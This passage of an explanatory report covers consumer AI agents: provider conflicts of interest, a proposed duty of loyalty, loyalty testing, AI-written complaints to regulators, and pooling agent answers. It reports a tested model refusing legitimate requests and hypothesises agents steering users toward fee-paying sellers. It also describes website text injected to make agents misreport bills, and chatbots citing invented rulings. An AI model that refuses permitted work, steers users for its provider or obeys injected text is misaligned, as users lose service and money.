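| Knowing what other customers pay | The agent sees advertised offers, but not other people's bills |
| Seeing how the provider set the price | The agent sees only what the provider hands over |
| Making the provider answer or pay | Still takes a regulator or a court |

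An agent could save her much of the 133 hours a year estimated earlier for 400 reviews. If it did them all and found a real problem in one of every 50, she would have eight cases to look at, which would take 40 minutes at five minutes each. But if it also wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, she would get about 20 false alarms, and most of the complaints it suggested would be mistaken.

Monitoring alone would also not pay for a subscription. If each review recovers 25 cents, as assumed earlier, 400 reviews a year recover €100, while OpenAI's cheaper plan costs $240 a year. Muse is free for ordinary use, but Meta plans to earn money from it in another way.

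### When the agent's provider earns from sellers

Meta intends to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Suppose the competitor offering internet access for €31 a month pays no fee, while another company charges €34 and pays Meta €40 per new customer. If the agent recommends the second company, Meta gains €40 and the worker pays €36 a year more than she needed to. She would probably be pleased, because her bill has fallen from €41 to €34. The fee also gives Meta a reason to prefer that she switch, since Meta earns nothing when an agent wins a refund from her old provider.

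This doesn't prove that Muse steers anyone, but a user would have trouble finding out because she doesn't see the offers her agent rejected. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes a similar conflict at Amazon, whose shopping agent draws on a customer's full shopping history. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products and those of its advertisers against others.

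An agent may also know how much its user can afford. The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing". A seller who learned that the worker would pay up to €40 would have little reason to offer her €31. Subscriptions reduce these conflicts, although a company can charge both its users and the sellers.

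### The Stanford proposal for a duty of loyalty

Genasci Smith and colleagues at Stanford University proposed that US law impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy consumer agents. The duty would fall on the companies because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. It would include at least four obligations.

| Obligation | Example |
|---|---|
| Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent | Tell the worker that one internet company pays €40 per customer |
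| Do not steer users towards the company's own or its partners' products against their interests | Do not rank the €34 offer first because of the fee |
| Use the data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to more | Do not use her bills to target advertising |
| Get consent before certain high-stakes actions | Ask before moving her savings |

The duty would apply only while an agent acts with a user's authority, and would start with sectors that already have similar duties, such as finance and healthcare. An agent that compares internet contracts might therefore not be covered at first. The closest proposal in Congress is the AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026. It would require agent providers to register with the FTC and forbid agents from benefiting their provider at the user's expense.

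The alternative is to require disclosure and let people choose. Some may happily accept an agent that is free to use but earns commission, and the FTC's guidelines on endorsements already call for companies to disclose such connections. Disclosure may even work better with agents than it did with people, because an agent could quickly read a thousand fee schedules. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper by the law professor Christoph Busch, notes that disclosure rules are based on limits of human attention that agents do not share.

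But the agent that reads the fee schedule for a user may also earn the fee. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to assess it and an alternative they can switch to. They still make disclosure the first obligation in their own proposal.

A duty of loyalty also has problems, the first being that its meaning is unclear. Participants in a workshop described in Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* disagreed about whether a loyal agent must only avoid harming its user or must actively advance her interests. An agent that recommends the €34 contract might meet the first standard, since she still saves €7 a month, but would fail the second.

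It may also be unclear who owes the duty. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that an agent has no single locus of loyalty, because the companies that train, host and develop it, the suppliers of its tools and its users all shape what it does. Kolt (2026) warns that monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* says loyalty duties are a necessary start but probably not enough without measures such as antitrust enforcement. Loyalty to the user also does not protect other people, such as Leila, whose seat Jonas's agent gave up while being loyal to Jonas.

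On balance, the duty seems better than disclosure alone, because it forbids the steering instead of asking the user to spot it. But it would be hard to enforce. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits would not be enough, since users can't see a breach and each would usually lose little. A regulator or consumer organisation would have to compare many users' results to find a breach.

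### Testing an agent for loyalty

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026), commissioned by the Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, tried to define loyalty as behaviour that a tester can check. Greenwood gave gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, a list of duties based on a written contract and a set of user limits, such as $200 per purchase. The model answered 47 written requests, 40 from consumers and seven from businesses. Seven sets of fixed rules checked for particular behaviour, such as asking for confirmation before buying. A larger model judged whether each answer matched a description of what a loyal agent would do.

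In the April 2026 run, the model passed the confirmation check every time. The judge passed 33 of the 40 consumer answers (82.5%) and all seven business answers. In each of the seven failures, the model refused to do something it should have done. When a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, for example, it replied that it could only carry out transactions with specific vendors. An agent this cautious might refuse to look into an internet bill.

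The test provides much less evidence about conflicts of interest. Only two consumer requests and one business request tested for them, and the model passed all three. An agent that favoured paying sellers half the time would still pass all three one time in eight. In one of them, the model was supposed to disclose its links to sellers when it recommended a television, but it passed the rule-based check without explicitly mentioning them.

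Greenwood presents the results as a baseline for the method, not as certification that any product is loyal. The model had instructions to be loyal and no commission at stake, whereas a commercial provider writes its own instructions. A test of Muse or Dots would need real offers, some that pay the provider and some that don't.

Greenwood also surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on 19 April 2026. None included a duty of loyalty. Through warnings, disclaimers and limits on liability, they generally left users with the risk of relying on the product. Paying for a better plan generally made no difference. The survey predates Dots and Muse and did not include Meta. Companies that sell software to law firms often accept limited duties of this kind because their customers need confidentiality, so Greenwood thinks the providers chose their consumer terms. Even Consumer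 Reports, which works with Stanford on loyal agents, rules out a "fiduciary" relationship with users in its own terms.

### AI-written complaints and regulators' workload

In 2025, before Dots and Muse existed, many European data protection authorities received far more complaints than in 2024, and several attributed part of the rise to chatbots, which make complaining easier.

| Authority | Received in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
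|---|---|---|
| France | 20,150 complaints | +10% |
| Ireland | 16,160 new cases | +45% |
| Bavaria (private sector) | 9,746 complaints and similar reports | +61% |
| Berlin | 8,436 complaints and enquiries, January to November | About +50% |
| Hesse | 6,070 complaints | +58% |
| Lower Saxony | 4,022 complaints | +70% |
| European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) | 2,725 complaints | +391% |

The French figure is from Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches*, the Bavarian figure is from PPC Land's *Bavaria's data watchdog hit a record 9,746 complaints in 2025*, and the Hessian figure is from heise online's *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches*.

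According to LfD Niedersachsen's *Datenschutzbeschwerden erreichen 2025 Rekordniveau* (2026), chatbots contribute to the rise in complaints because those built into search engines often suggest complaining to the state's data protection authority and supply a draft letter. Some complaints still contained parts of the conversation with the chatbot. None of these figures separates AI-written complaints from the rest, and other causes also contributed. More than 750 of Lower Saxony's complaints, for example, concerned private video surveillance. The same chatbots are available in France as in Germany, yet complaints in France rose by only 10%.

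The authorities welcome easier access but see problems with it. Berlin's regulator has received complaints that cite court rulings invented by a chatbot, and it finds that chatbots' predictions give people false hopes of winning (BlnBDI, *Zahl der Datenschutzeingaben um 50 Prozent gestiegen*, 2026). In Ireland, a quarter of the regulator's 295 staff deal directly with complaints, which meant about 220 new cases each in 2025. One commissioner advised people to "submit something short and to the point" (Irish Examiner, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, 2026).

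The EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, had the steepest rise in complaints. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* that only 133 of the 2,725 complaints it received were admissible. The total was 2,170 higher than in 2024, but the number of admissible complaints rose by only about 25, or 23%. This is an extreme case, because chatbots seem to have sent the EDPS many complaints that belonged elsewhere.

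The strain on a national regulator is clearer in Ireland, where the Data Protection Commission (2026) concluded 11,734 cases in 2025, 12% more than in 2024, while new cases rose by 45%. By these figures, new cases exceeded concluded ones by roughly 700 in 2024 and by more than 4,400 in 2025. Bavaria's regulator, BayLDA (2026), says the growing caseload leaves less room for advice that could prevent breaches.

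So far, then, cheap complaints have mostly added to the queue. They could still help enforcement, because a regulator that receives 1,000 complaints about the same internet provider has learned something that no single complaint would show. But at three hours each, they would take 3,000 hours to handle one by one. If a consumer organisation checked the bills and submitted them as one representative complaint, the regulator might need 100. (These hours are invented.)

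Personal agents could make the problem much worse. If 1% of 10 million users each let their agent file one complaint a year, that would be 100,000 complaints, six times the number of new cases in Ireland in 2025. Agents should at least check that a complaint is going to the right authority and that the rulings it cites exist.

### Can a business refuse a customer's agent?

A personal agent can't monitor a company that blocks it. In March 2026 a US court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon. An appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August, finding that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer-hacking law, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. In the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court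 Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

Amazon called the agent "uniquely reckless" and asked the full court to reconsider (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

When Amazon lost its injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent, the court made a preliminary ruling on one kind of claim and did not order Amazon to make its website work for agents. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute lets retailers bar AI shopping agents.

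Shops have some good reason to be wary of agents, which may buy the wrong thing. Busch points out that existing EU rules leave it largely unclear whether the customer, the agent's provider or the shop should then bear the loss. But a company that could refuse any agent could also refuse the ones that compare its prices or question its bills. Shops should be free to turn away an agent that causes damage, but not one that only helps a customer avoid being overcharged.

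Refusal may matter less if agents stop using websites. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a Personal Agent Protocol, through which a customer's agent would deal directly with a shop's agent. The shop would then know about every comparison. It could make each customer a private offer, and there would be no public page where volunteers could compare prices as they did with Instacart.

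### Pooling what the agents find

The worker's agent lacked a comparison group, and other people's agents could supply one. Suppose 20,000 customers of her internet provider let their agents answer questions from a consumer organisation. The organisation asks whether each customer's bill rose by more than inflation, and 12% of the agents answer yes. It then asks a second question, learns that nearly all of those customers have been with the provider for more than five years, and files one complaint for all of them.

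Agents could also repeat the Instacart test every day without anyone having to join an hour-long video call. They would use accounts with real shopping histories, which automated test accounts lack. A union could likewise use its members' agents to find out which members had their shifts moved after sick leave.

Nobody appears to run such a pool yet. The closest project is Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*, a collaboration with Consumer Reports. Its plans include a neutral rating service for agents and a consumer-rights agent similar to Permission Slip.

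The simplest design would collect everyone's bills in one database, but a leak could be very damaging. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access to several services can infer illness, money trouble or immigration status that its user never disclosed. It is safer to leave the bills with the agents and collect only answers, and the agents can blur even those. Each agent tosses a virtual coin. On heads it answers truthfully, and on tails it tosses again and says yes or no at random. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is true, but the organisation can still work out the total:

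share who say yes = ½ × true share + ¼

If 31% say yes, the true share is about 12%. With 20,000 answers, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points. With 200, it is about 13 points, which makes the method useless for a small union branch. Blurred answers also can't prove that any particular member lost money, so the organisation would have to ask some members for their actual bills before going to court.

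Anonymity makes cheating easier. If a rival internet company registered 1,000 fake customers whose agents always said yes, the share of yes answers would rise from 12% to about 16% in a survey that collected plain answers. The organisation's estimate would rise to about 19% if it collected blurred answers, because the fake customers' agents would ignore the coin. The organisation would have to check that members are real customers, perhaps by asking each for one bill, without linking their names to later answers.

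The provider could also recognise agents and show them better prices than people see, or hide text on its website that instructs them to report a normal bill (prompt injection). Busch notes that EU law protects consumers from manipulative website design but offers no equivalent protection to their agents. Asking a few hundred members to compare their agents' answers with what they see on their own screens would catch some of this interference.

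The pool would also depend on the companies that run the agents. If most members used Muse, Meta's software would produce most of the evidence, and Meta could stop it from answering questions about businesses that pay Meta. A consumer organisation could avoid this by running its own agent, but that would be expensive. Consumer Reports has already handed its Permission Slip app to a company, and an agent that watches bills all day needs far more computing power than Permission Slip, which sends standard requests.
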